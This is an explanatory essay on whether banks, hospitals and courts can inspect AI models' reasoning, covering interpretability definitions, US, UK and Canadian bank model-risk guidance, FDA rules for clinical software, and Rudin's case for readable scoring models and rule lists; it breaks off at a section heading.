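# Interpretability and trust in high-stakes AI decisions: can institutions inspect a model's reasoning?

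## What it means to inspect a model's reasoning

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the extent to which a person can understand the inner workings of a model. It matters outside computer science because banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies act on the outputs of models that nobody can fully follow. A bank may use a model to score loan applicants, and a court may use one to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Regulators, lawyers and researchers disagree about whether an institution must be able to inspect a model's reasoning before relying on it, and whether such inspection is possible. "Reasoning" here means the computation that leads from input to output, whether or not that computation counts as thinking.

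Official bodies differ on which decisions count as high-stakes. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, focuses most on "critical" business: dealings with customers, core activities such as underwriting, and the calculation of the capital a bank must hold. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives cases where life and liberty are at stake as its example of severe consequences. Unlike picking an advertisement, all of these are cases where a wrong output can seriously harm someone, often someone who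 had no say in the choice of model.

### From an application to a score

A model of this kind takes in numbers and gives out a number. For a loan application the inputs might be income, debt and years at the current address. For a scan they are the brightness values of the pixels. The simplest models multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results:

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × years at address + constant

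A lender who sees that w₂ is −0.5 knows that each extra pound of debt lowers the score by half a point, whatever else is on the applicant's form.

The weights come from training. A typical training program starts with arbitrary weights, runs the model on thousands of past applications, compares the outputs with what those borrowers later did, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps many times, producing a rule that no person wrote.

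A neural network consists of many small, similar calculations arranged in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a simple non-linear step, for example passing on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the score. A single unit can be easy to understand. Suppose one subtracts 40% of an applicant's yearly income from her yearly debt payments. Its output stays at zero until the payments pass 40% of income and rises from there, which is a rule a loan officer would recognise. But units deeper in the network take inputs from hundreds of other units, many of which correspond to nothing a loan officer has a word for. Because of the non-linear step, the same weight can also strongly affect one applicant's score and have no effect on another's, so no single description of what the weight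 does applies to every applicant.

Size also makes models hard to inspect. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining Explanations* that ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 50 million learned parameters (the weights and constants set during training) and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one image. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion parameters. Language models also choose each word partly at random, so the same input may produce different outputs.

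Gilpin and colleagues point out that a list of all a network's parameters and operations is a complete explanation of the network, but is useless to a human reader. They therefore separate completeness (how accurately an account describes the system) from interpretability (whether a person can understand the account), and hold that it is difficult to have both at once. Even simple kinds of model can be too large for a person to understand. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of if-then questions, is a standard example of a readable model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a psychological theory that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees because it considers a model readable only if a person can reasonably inspect the whole thing and calculate the output for a given input.

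### Three sources of opacity

Scale is only one reason people may be unable to follow a model. In an influential 2016 article, Jenna Burrell identified three causes of opacity, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out in full. The first is secrecy, where a company or state tries to protect itself, and possibly to deceive, by concealing how a system works. The second is lack of technical training, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third is scale, or more exactly a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason.

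A hospital that licenses a scan-reading network may face all three kinds of opacity at once. The vendor withholds the weights, the hospital's staff lack the training to read them, and even a specialist with full access would be looking at 50 million numbers. A contract or a court order can end secrecy, although *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) notes that companies and governments have clear interests in keeping it. The same paper recommends education and independent experts to address the lack of training, and simpler models, which may be less accurate, to address scale. Only opacity from scale raises the question of whether anyone could inspect the model.

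*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that decision-makers can use claims of technical opacity to escape accountability. It argues that useful disclosure is easier than they suggest, because an institution can reveal a system's objective and training data even if no one can read the weights. That is a fair point about accountability, but the objective and the data are not enough to know how the model handled a particular applicant.

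### Interpretability and explainability

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human, for example why it recommended accepting a credit application. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and therefore how it arrived at the output. On these definitions every interpretable model is explainable, but a black box may be explainable too, because someone can describe how it behaves without following what happens inside. Both properties come in degrees, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may only get the answer "yes, to a certain extent".

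NIST uses the two words the other way round. In its 2023 framework, which it is now revising, explainability covers "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability covers "why" and what the decision means to the user. This usage is based on a review of experimental psychology in NIST (2021), where interpreting an output means placing it in the context of the system's purpose and the user's goals and values. A rule requiring an "interpretable" model would therefore require a view of the mechanism under the Institute's definition, but a meaningful account of the output under NIST's. Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. Gilpin and colleagues, whose survey the Institute's paper draws on, hold that explainable models are always interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) complains that some papers with "explainability"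 in the title are about interpretability, and vice versa.

The distinction holds even though the terms for it are used inconsistently. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates transparency ("how does the model work?") from post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"). It also divides transparency into three levels: the entire model, its individual parts, and the algorithm that trained it. A reader can understand one level without understanding another. As the account of training above shows, someone can follow the training procedure and have no idea what the trained network computes.

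A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. One common type, feature attribution, scores how much each input contributed to the output; LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. An insurer might tell a customer that her premium reflects her driving history (40%), her type of vehicle (30%) and her location (20%). A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. A lender might tell a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

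These examples are local because each concerns one decision. A global explanation describes the patterns in a model's overall behaviour. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest that local explanation suits someone who needs a justification for a specific decision, such as a rejected loan, while global explanation suits someone looking for bias. A bank's validators and its supervisor mostly need global explanations, and the customer mostly needs local ones. Neither can replace the other, because an accurate account of one refusal will not reveal that the model refuses applicants from one district far more often than those from other districts, and a list of the factors that matter most across all applicants does not explain why a particular applicant was turned down.

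### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. In one of their examples, developers train a text generator on explanations written by people and then attach it to a model. The generator will produce sensible-looking reasons, but they may have nothing to do with the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge's mistaken belief has legal consequences.

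An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights the words supposedly behind each output. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents the computation. People also cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it.

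Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, because every explanation simplifies. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or set of inputs. They apply the same standard to supposedly readable models, because a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also has to be checked. For example, researchers had treated attention, a component that weights different parts of a network's input, as a direct view of the network's reasoning until later studies cast doubt on that interpretation.

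### Trust and warranted reliance

People can trust a model for bad reasons. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) say that a person trusts a model when she believes it will keep to some "contract" and accepts the risk that it will not. The contract might be that the model predicts defaults correctly, or that it does not discriminate by race. Her trust is warranted only if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. A loan officer who trusts a scoring tool because of its polished interface would go on trusting it if the predictions got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the tool is excellent. Researchers could test for this by measuring users' trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. How much trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

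For an institution, "reliance" is a better word than "trust", since a bank can act on a score without any feelings about it. Reliance is warranted when the institution has good evidence for it, rather than just confidence.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust, and most of the disagreement over inspection is about how much trust each can justify. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, as when a doctor gains credibility by citing respectable studies. The user must understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process must match her own idea of good reasoning. A layperson with no view on how to diagnose a rare disease gains no intrinsic trust from a diagnostic model, however simple it is. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses. It is trust in the evaluation, and is warranted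 only to the extent that the tested cases resemble future ones.

### The argument for inspection

The case for making inspection a condition of use has four steps:

1. An institution may act on a high-stakes output only if its reliance on that output is warranted.
2. Good past results alone do not warrant reliance.
3. What is missing can come only from inspecting the model's reasoning.
4. So an institution must inspect the model's reasoning before it acts on a high-stakes output.

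The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. Two observations by Doshi-Velez and Kim support the second premise. For complex tasks, nobody can list every situation in which a system might fail, and a lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode in full. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was tested on and those it handles in use, also supports the premise, because a good record on last year's applicants is weak evidence about applicants of a new kind. Their paper partly supports the third premise too, since people who can see a system's reasoning can check whether it is sound even when they cannot write a test for what they want.

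The word "only" in the third premise is harder to defend. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves exempt aircraft collision avoidance from the need for explanation, although errors there can kill, and they accept that people can trust an imperfect system if the problem has been studied well enough and validated in real use. Purpose-built tests, expert judgement and monitoring in use might also supply some of what a bare record lacks. "Inspecting" is ambiguous too, since it could mean reading the model itself or a post-hoc explanation of it.

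Five views differ on these steps. Advocates of models that people can read accept all the premises and define "inspecting" strictly, so that only a model with a legible structure qualifies. Those who would permit an opaque model with explained outputs accept the first two premises, and the third only if a good post-hoc explanation counts as inspection. Defenders of tested performance accept the first premise. They reject the second where testing is rigorous enough, and the third wherever more testing or monitoring could close the gap. The view that people are owed reasons rests instead on a duty to the person affected, which would remain even if the institution were fully justified in relying on the model. Researchers who try to read the internal workings of large models can accept the whole argument and dispute only the common assumption that such models are too large to inspect.

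## What supervisors ask before an institution relies on a model

Bank supervisors agree that good past results alone do not justify relying on a model. American supervisors therefore ask banks to practise model risk management, the routines by which a bank builds, checks, approves and monitors its models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described these routines in April 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under both versions, a bank should judge a model's design as well as its results, but neither version requires that someone be able to follow the model's computation before the bank uses it.

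### One credit model, from purpose to inventory

Suppose a bank wants to estimate the chance that a personal loan applicant will default within two years. Its developers build a model that adds up the results of 500 decision trees. A person can follow any one tree, but not all of them together.

Under SR 26-2, development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, which guides the choice of data, methods and tests. For a bank's loan model, the purpose might be to decide on unsecured loans of up to $20,000. The statement also matters after launch, because even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if staff misuse it, the agencies warn. For example, the loan model's scores might be misleading if the marketing department used them to set credit-card limits.

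The developers train the model on past loans and test it on loans they held back. Out-of-sample testing uses borrowers left out of the training data, and out-of-time testing uses borrowers from a different period, which gives some warning of distribution shift. Developers may also try other assumptions and methods, and check whether the data are relevant and good enough.

People able to judge the model objectively then validate it, generally before its first use, by checking that it works as intended and establishing its limits. A bank with an urgent business need may start using the model earlier, but it should then tell the relevant people about the model's limits and consider controls such as restricting its use.

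Validation includes a review of conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. Suppose the trees treat a blank "employer's telephone" field as a sign of low risk. This worked in the training data because branch staff skipped the field for customers they already knew. Once the bank takes applications online, strangers will leave the field blank too. Tests on the held-back loans will not reveal the problem, because those loans all came through branches. A validator who can see that the model relies on the field, and who knows how branches work, has a good chance of spotting the problem.

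Another part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what later happened. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, the bank should expect about 400 defaults. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20. A count of 425 could then easily be due to chance, but a count of 520 almost certainly could not. Real defaults tend to rise together in a recession, so validators must allow for larger deviations. They also have to wait two years for the full results, and they never learn whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

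Ongoing monitoring gives earlier warnings by tracking changes in products, customers, data and markets. When a lender starts taking online applications, the share of blank telephone fields might jump from 5% to 60% within a month, long before any extra defaults appear. Staff who track that share will notice the change without having read any of the model's decision trees, but they won't know that the model rewards blank fields unless someone tests for it.

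Validation needs people who can get a model changed. The agencies call this effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation. A validator who knows nothing about branch practice would lack the expertise to question the telephone field, and one whose bonus depends on the launch date would lack independence. A validator lacks standing if the head of lending can ignore her objections. She can test the field without reading all 500 trees, by blanking it on 1,000 real applications, running the model again and seeing how far the scores move. But she has to suspect the field first, and she may not do so when the model has hundreds of inputs.

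The bank also records the model in an inventory, with enough information to understand its risks both alone and in combination with other models. If the mortgage and credit-card models take data from the same application form, the blank field could cause errors in all three models at once. How much work each step takes depends on the model's materiality, which combines the importance of its purpose with the amount of business it affects. A bank may only need to identify an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it material.

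### What changed between 2011 and 2026

The agencies kept effective challenge almost unchanged in the revision. In 2011 they said it depended on incentives, competence and influence, which is close to the current list. They narrowed or loosened other parts of the guidance. They now define a model as a "complex" quantitative method and exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic. They also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

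The treatment of conceptual soundness matters most for inspection. SR 11-7 divided validation into the same three parts but placed benchmarking, which compares a model's outputs with another model's, under ongoing monitoring. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its partners accept that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be impractical, and that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models. A bank can therefore use evidence about a model's outputs to support a judgement about its design.

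The agencies do not define "interpretability measures," but the phrase probably covers post-hoc explanations such as feature attribution. If faithful, such an explanation might rank the blank telephone field among the most important inputs and so lead the validator to the problem. Benchmarking is a useful check but a weak substitute for knowing what a model relies on. The validator might compare the 500 trees with a simple weighted score that leaves the field out. The two models would disagree about applicants with blank fields, so she would know where to look but not which model was right. If the benchmark model had learned from the same branch loans and used the same field, the two might agree and share the mistake.

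The expectations for documentation also changed. Under SR 11-7, a bank's records had to be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operated, its limitations and its main assumptions. A bank whose own developers could not follow its model would have struggled to meet that expectation in full. In SR 26-2, the agencies say adequate documentation helps with continuity, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and fixing models, but they no longer say it should enable outsiders to understand the model.

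The OCC bulletin that announced the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded a more explicit text, the 2021 booklet on model risk in the *Comptroller's Handbook*. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the booklet updated the 2011 guidance to cover AI. In 2021, the OCC defined explainability as the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand an AI system's decision processes and outcomes.

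The agencies also state that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. The 2011 guidance did not have the force of law either, but the new wording removes much of the pressure examiners could apply by citing the text. In a footnote, the agencies still reserve the right to act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

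A second footnote excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which can take actions such as starting a payment. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and tell banks to use their existing risk management and governance to choose suitable controls. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that this leaves bankers to work out the problems of agentic AI by themselves.

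The agencies left out the systems whose opacity had worried the OCC most. According to Mayer Brown's *Supervisory Expectations For Artificial Intelligence Outlined By US OCC* (2022), an OCC official told Congress in May 2022 that banks might be unable to apply model risk management at all to systems that are hard to explain. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) quotes a later OCC risk report that lists "lack of explainability" and "validation challenges" among the problems of more advanced AI.

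### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic systems

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers ordinary AI systems. Its announcement's title uses the term that federal agencies adopted for AI after an executive order earlier that autumn.

The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and leaves other models to the April guidance. The framework groups sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. Examiners may classify a system by those consequences, how much agency the bank gives it and how much human oversight it has, rather than by its technical sophistication.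 For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The April guidance gives opacity more weight, at least indirectly, because it treats a model's inherent risk as rising with its complexity.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors in the framework's example of how to sort systems into risk tiers: explainability, the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its customer or financial impact, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, and provenance. For explainability, examiners would consider whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for its legal obligations, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). Those obligations include adverse action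 notices, in which American lenders tell applicants why they were refused.

The same article places real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, the critical tier, and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2. At the other end, Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4 as uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. The tiers do not come with fixed controls, so a low explainability score does not bar a system from use, but it is one of several reasons for an examiner to expect more safeguards.

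The standard for an explanation therefore depends on its legal purpose. Suppose a bank uses an agent that reads an applicant's bank statements, sends the figures to a separate scoring model and recommends a refusal. If the scoring model is a short list of weighted factors, staff can trace the refusal to a factor such as high debt. If a language model instead weighed the statements itself and then wrote a paragraph of reasons, staff still need evidence that those reasons led to the recommendation. Without that evidence, the refusal notice may give the applicant the wrong reasons.

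The OCC also treats opacity as a compliance problem. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the complexity, opacity, speed and capacity to act of these systems may make it harder for a bank to explain an outcome or detect that it has broken a rule, but the bank's legal obligations stay the same.

Reconstructing what a system did is a different task from explaining it. The OCC includes documentation and auditability among the components that provide assurance. A National Law Review article on the OCC framework's security and privacy provisions lists records "sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions" among the practices it supports. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* advises banks to preserve the relevant inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals,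 overrides and system changes.

The bank needs such records because it cannot count on rerunning a language model to get the same output, especially if the vendor has since changed the model. A good log of the refused applicant's case would show which statements the agent read, what score it received and which employee approved the refusal. An auditor could use it to find a missing document or an unauthorised step. But even a complete log would not show why the language model treated a monthly payment to a relative as a debt, so the bank could still be unable to explain the decision.

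Several of the framework's other safeguards also work without access to the model's computation. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that a bank may define a system's permitted actions in terms it can test, and that examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. Steptoe adds that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its behaviour changes with updates and prompts. According to the National Law Review, human reviewers may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action, and a high volume of approvals may undermine their oversight. These conditions resemble effective challenge, but they apply to individual decisions as well as to the model.

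The framework creates no new supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and Mayer Brown notes that most of its provisions concern what a bank "may" or "could" do. But an examiner can still use it to decide what to ask a bank under existing rules.

The agencies also plan to gather evidence for further measures. In the April bulletin, the OCC said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) from 24 April to 2 June did not include one. Steptoe doesn't mention one either in its account of the regulatory background to the November framework, although it covers the April guidance and state bank supervisors' September framework. This weakly suggests that the request had not appeared by mid-November 2026.

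### Canada, the United Kingdom and the problem of risk tiers

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly. Many of the others implied it in what they required of banks. Boards and senior managers need to understand models well enough to challenge them, and developers must document a model's theory, logic and limitations. Validators, who must be independent of the developers, have to judge whether the model is conceptually sound. Under the 2011 American guidance, business staff should also be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs make no sense. These tasks are hard to do well if nobody can explain how the model works.

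In its 2023 draft of Guideline E-23, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions expected validation to ensure that the relevant stakeholders could understand a model. No other guideline in the review included this expectation explicitly. The Office published the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model includes machine-learning methods.

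The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its principles for banks in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the PRA describes explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. This definition is closer to what the field usually calls interpretability. The PRA also expects banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to users and other stakeholders.

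Under the UK principles, a bank may also consider a model's interpretability, explainability and transparency when it assesses the model's complexity. A model that is harder to follow can therefore end up in a higher risk tier, where the bank must examine it more rigorously. The American agencies similarly treat complexity as a source of inherent risk and ask for more rigorous oversight of material models.

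Under risk tiers, explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it. A bank can easily explain a credit score with ten weighted factors, and that simplicity also helps place the score in a lower-risk tier. The model with 500 trees is harder to explain and faces closer scrutiny partly for that reason. This is a sensible way to allocate scrutiny, but it leaves open what the bank should do when scrutiny cannot produce the understanding that the rules assume. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect complex AI models to have difficulty complying with the rules, and suggest allowing some of them under safeguards despite their limited explainability.

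In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, objected that a "black box" that bank staff did not understand well gave no confidence in a bank's credit ratings. Later, under Basel III, it removed the most advanced modelling options for certain kinds of risk and set floors on the inputs and outputs of banks' own models. An output floor stops a bank's models from lowering its capital requirement below a set share of what the standard formula gives. This limits the damage from a wrong model, even if nobody understands the error.

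Insurance supervisors are more explicit. In a 2025 paper summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors says that supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where they materially affect customers or solvency. Insurers could use only simple systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and tune traditional models. Where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations, they could consider a simpler alternative. If a very complex system cannot be explained as well as desired, the Association recommends additional measures such as human oversight and better data management, rather than a ban.

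### Medical software

American medical law gives inspection a more definite role. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions is not legally a medical device, so its maker does not need to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must work with medical information but must not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software for decisions about a patient.

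A program that recommends a blood thinner and displays the relevant guideline and the patient's age and kidney function could qualify, because a doctor can check each of these against their own knowledge. A neural network that looks for strokes in brain scans could not qualify because it analyses images, no matter how well its makers explained it.

In its guidance on the exemption, the FDA recommends that makers describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language, and show the clinician which patient information the software used or lacked. The FDA also considers how much time the clinician has, since a doctor who must act within minutes may not have time to review anything. In a January 2026 revision, it relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, but the need for independent review remains.

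The "basis" for a recommendation is a looser standard than the computation that produced it. A doctor might confirm that a guideline supports the blood thinner a program recommends without knowing how the program selected that guideline from hundreds of others. She can still judge whether the recommendation suits the patient, which is often what matters at the bedside. Her review is less useful for finding omissions, such as a better treatment that the program never displayed.

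Software outside the exemption is generally subject to device regulation, and makers of higher-risk products must give the FDA evidence of safety and performance. Many show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which can require less new clinical evidence than a full application. The FDA can clear or approve a scan-reading network in this way even if nobody can follow its computation. A clinician's ability to review the basis of a recommendation can remove the need for the FDA to examine performance, whereas a bank validating a material credit model should examine both the model's design and its results.

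The two systems also differ in who does the checking. A bank validates a model for its own customers and use, even when it buys the model from a vendor that withholds the code. The FDA assesses the evidence that a maker submits for the product as a whole. FDA clearance does not establish that the network will perform as well at a hospital whose patients or scanners differ from those in the maker's studies.

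## The view that high-stakes decisions need models people can read

The validator who checked the 500 trees had to suspect the telephone field before she could test it. In a short points table, the field would have had its own line, and she would have found the problem by reading. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that institutions should, when they can, build a model that needs no added explanation instead of attaching explanations to a black box.

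Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces the outputs of the first. If the second model always matched the first, the institution could use it instead. Otherwise, some of the explanations are wrong, and nobody knows which. A lender whose explanations match its model for 90% of applicants gives the other 10% an account of a decision the model did not make. Rudin adds that even if the outputs match closely, the explanation may not be faithful, because the two models could reach the same answers using different inputs.

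This argument works against any explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but it is weaker against partial accounts. For example, the statement "the model never uses the applicant's postcode" can be true even though nobody could use it to reproduce the model's scores. Rudin objects that partial accounts often leave out too much to be useful, but whether they do depends on how well particular methods work.

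Rudin also has practical reasons for wanting simple models. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with about 3% for a form with three. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A published formula would show them that the tool leaves it out. She thinks people could read the model if its owner released it, so the obstacle is secrecy rather than size.

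### Points, rules and curves

Rudin usually calls a model interpretable if its builders have restricted its form so that people who know the subject can follow it. For tables of meaningful inputs, such as age and income, that often means limiting the model to a few terms. She does not think one definition can fit every field.

A scoring system gives each fact a small whole number of points. Doctors and criminologists wrote such tables by hand long before machine learning. RiskSLIM, an algorithm from Rudin's research group, produces them from data. One of its tables estimates whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24. It takes away a point for release at 40 or over. The total corresponds to a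 risk:

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for his age, so his score is 2 and his predicted risk of arrest is 73.1%. With the same record he would score 1 at age 30 (50.0%) and 0 at age 45 (26.9%). The risks follow the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(score − 1)), so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. A lawyer can check the sum on paper and can also object to what it counts, such as arrests rather than convictions.

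Finding good points is harder than using them. RiskSLIM looks for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise

average prediction loss + λ × number of inputs with non-zero points

where λ sets how much accuracy the builder will give up to drop an input. With only ten candidate inputs there are 21¹⁰ possible tables, or about 17 trillion. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model is much quicker, but Rudin says that it tends to give inaccurate tables. Newer algorithms can find the best table, or one close to it, within minutes for a moderate number of inputs. One of her medical collaborators had spent months trying to do it by hand.

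A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. CORELS, another algorithm that Rudin describes, produced this list from criminal records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
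- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, it adds a fourth rule only if that rule corrects at least 1% of all training cases. Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on the Broward County data. For men with no record, the list predicts that a 20-year-old will be arrested and a 21-year-old will not. A judge can see this flaw at once and decide how much weight to give the prediction.

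Decisions made by a long rule-based model can still have short explanations. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, one of which is having both a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts in arrears. Nobody could easily take in the whole model, but that one condition is a complete and accurate reason for refusing any applicant who meets it.

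Points and rules put people into a few groups. A generalised additive model allows smoother relationships:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + ... + fₖ(xₖ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of default, and b is a starting value. Each f is a curve that turns one input into a contribution. The function g puts the probability on a scale where contributions can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds. In the simple loan score with fixed weights, every curve is a straight line. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives the example of reoffending risk, which should fall with age and then level off, a pattern no straight line can represent.

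Because the model only adds the curves together, people can plot each one and change it. Suppose a loan model has b = −2.9, and an applicant's debts contribute +0.9 while her blank telephone field contributes −0.7. Her total is −2.7, a default risk of 6.3%. A validator who knows that the blank field reflects old branch habits can set its contribution to zero, which raises the total to −2.0 and the risk to 11.9%. The validator should then test the edited model again, since other inputs may carry part of the same pattern.

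A basic additive model cannot represent cases where the effect of one input depends on another, such as a debt level that is dangerous only for people with irregular incomes. Builders can add terms for pairs of inputs and plot each as a coloured grid. But people have to read every grid, so a model with hundreds of them would be readable only in principle.

### Asthma and the risk of death from pneumonia

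The best-known example of what reading a model can reveal comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another method, trained on the same data, produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

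The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home without the care that had kept them alive. The researchers chose not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

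Caruana and colleagues later fitted additive models with pairs of inputs to pneumonia data. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, but this time doctors could see the term and remove or redraw it. The models were about as accurate as opaque methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

Like the blank telephone field, the asthma rule would have passed tests on held-back cases, because those patients had received the same intensive care. But the case does not prove that a hospital must use the readable model for its decisions. The researchers found the rule by reading one model, then worried that another had learned it too. A hospital could likewise train a readable model only to look for misleading patterns. It would then have to test whether the neural network had learned them, and it might miss any that only the network had learned.

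### Why a simple model might be among the good ones

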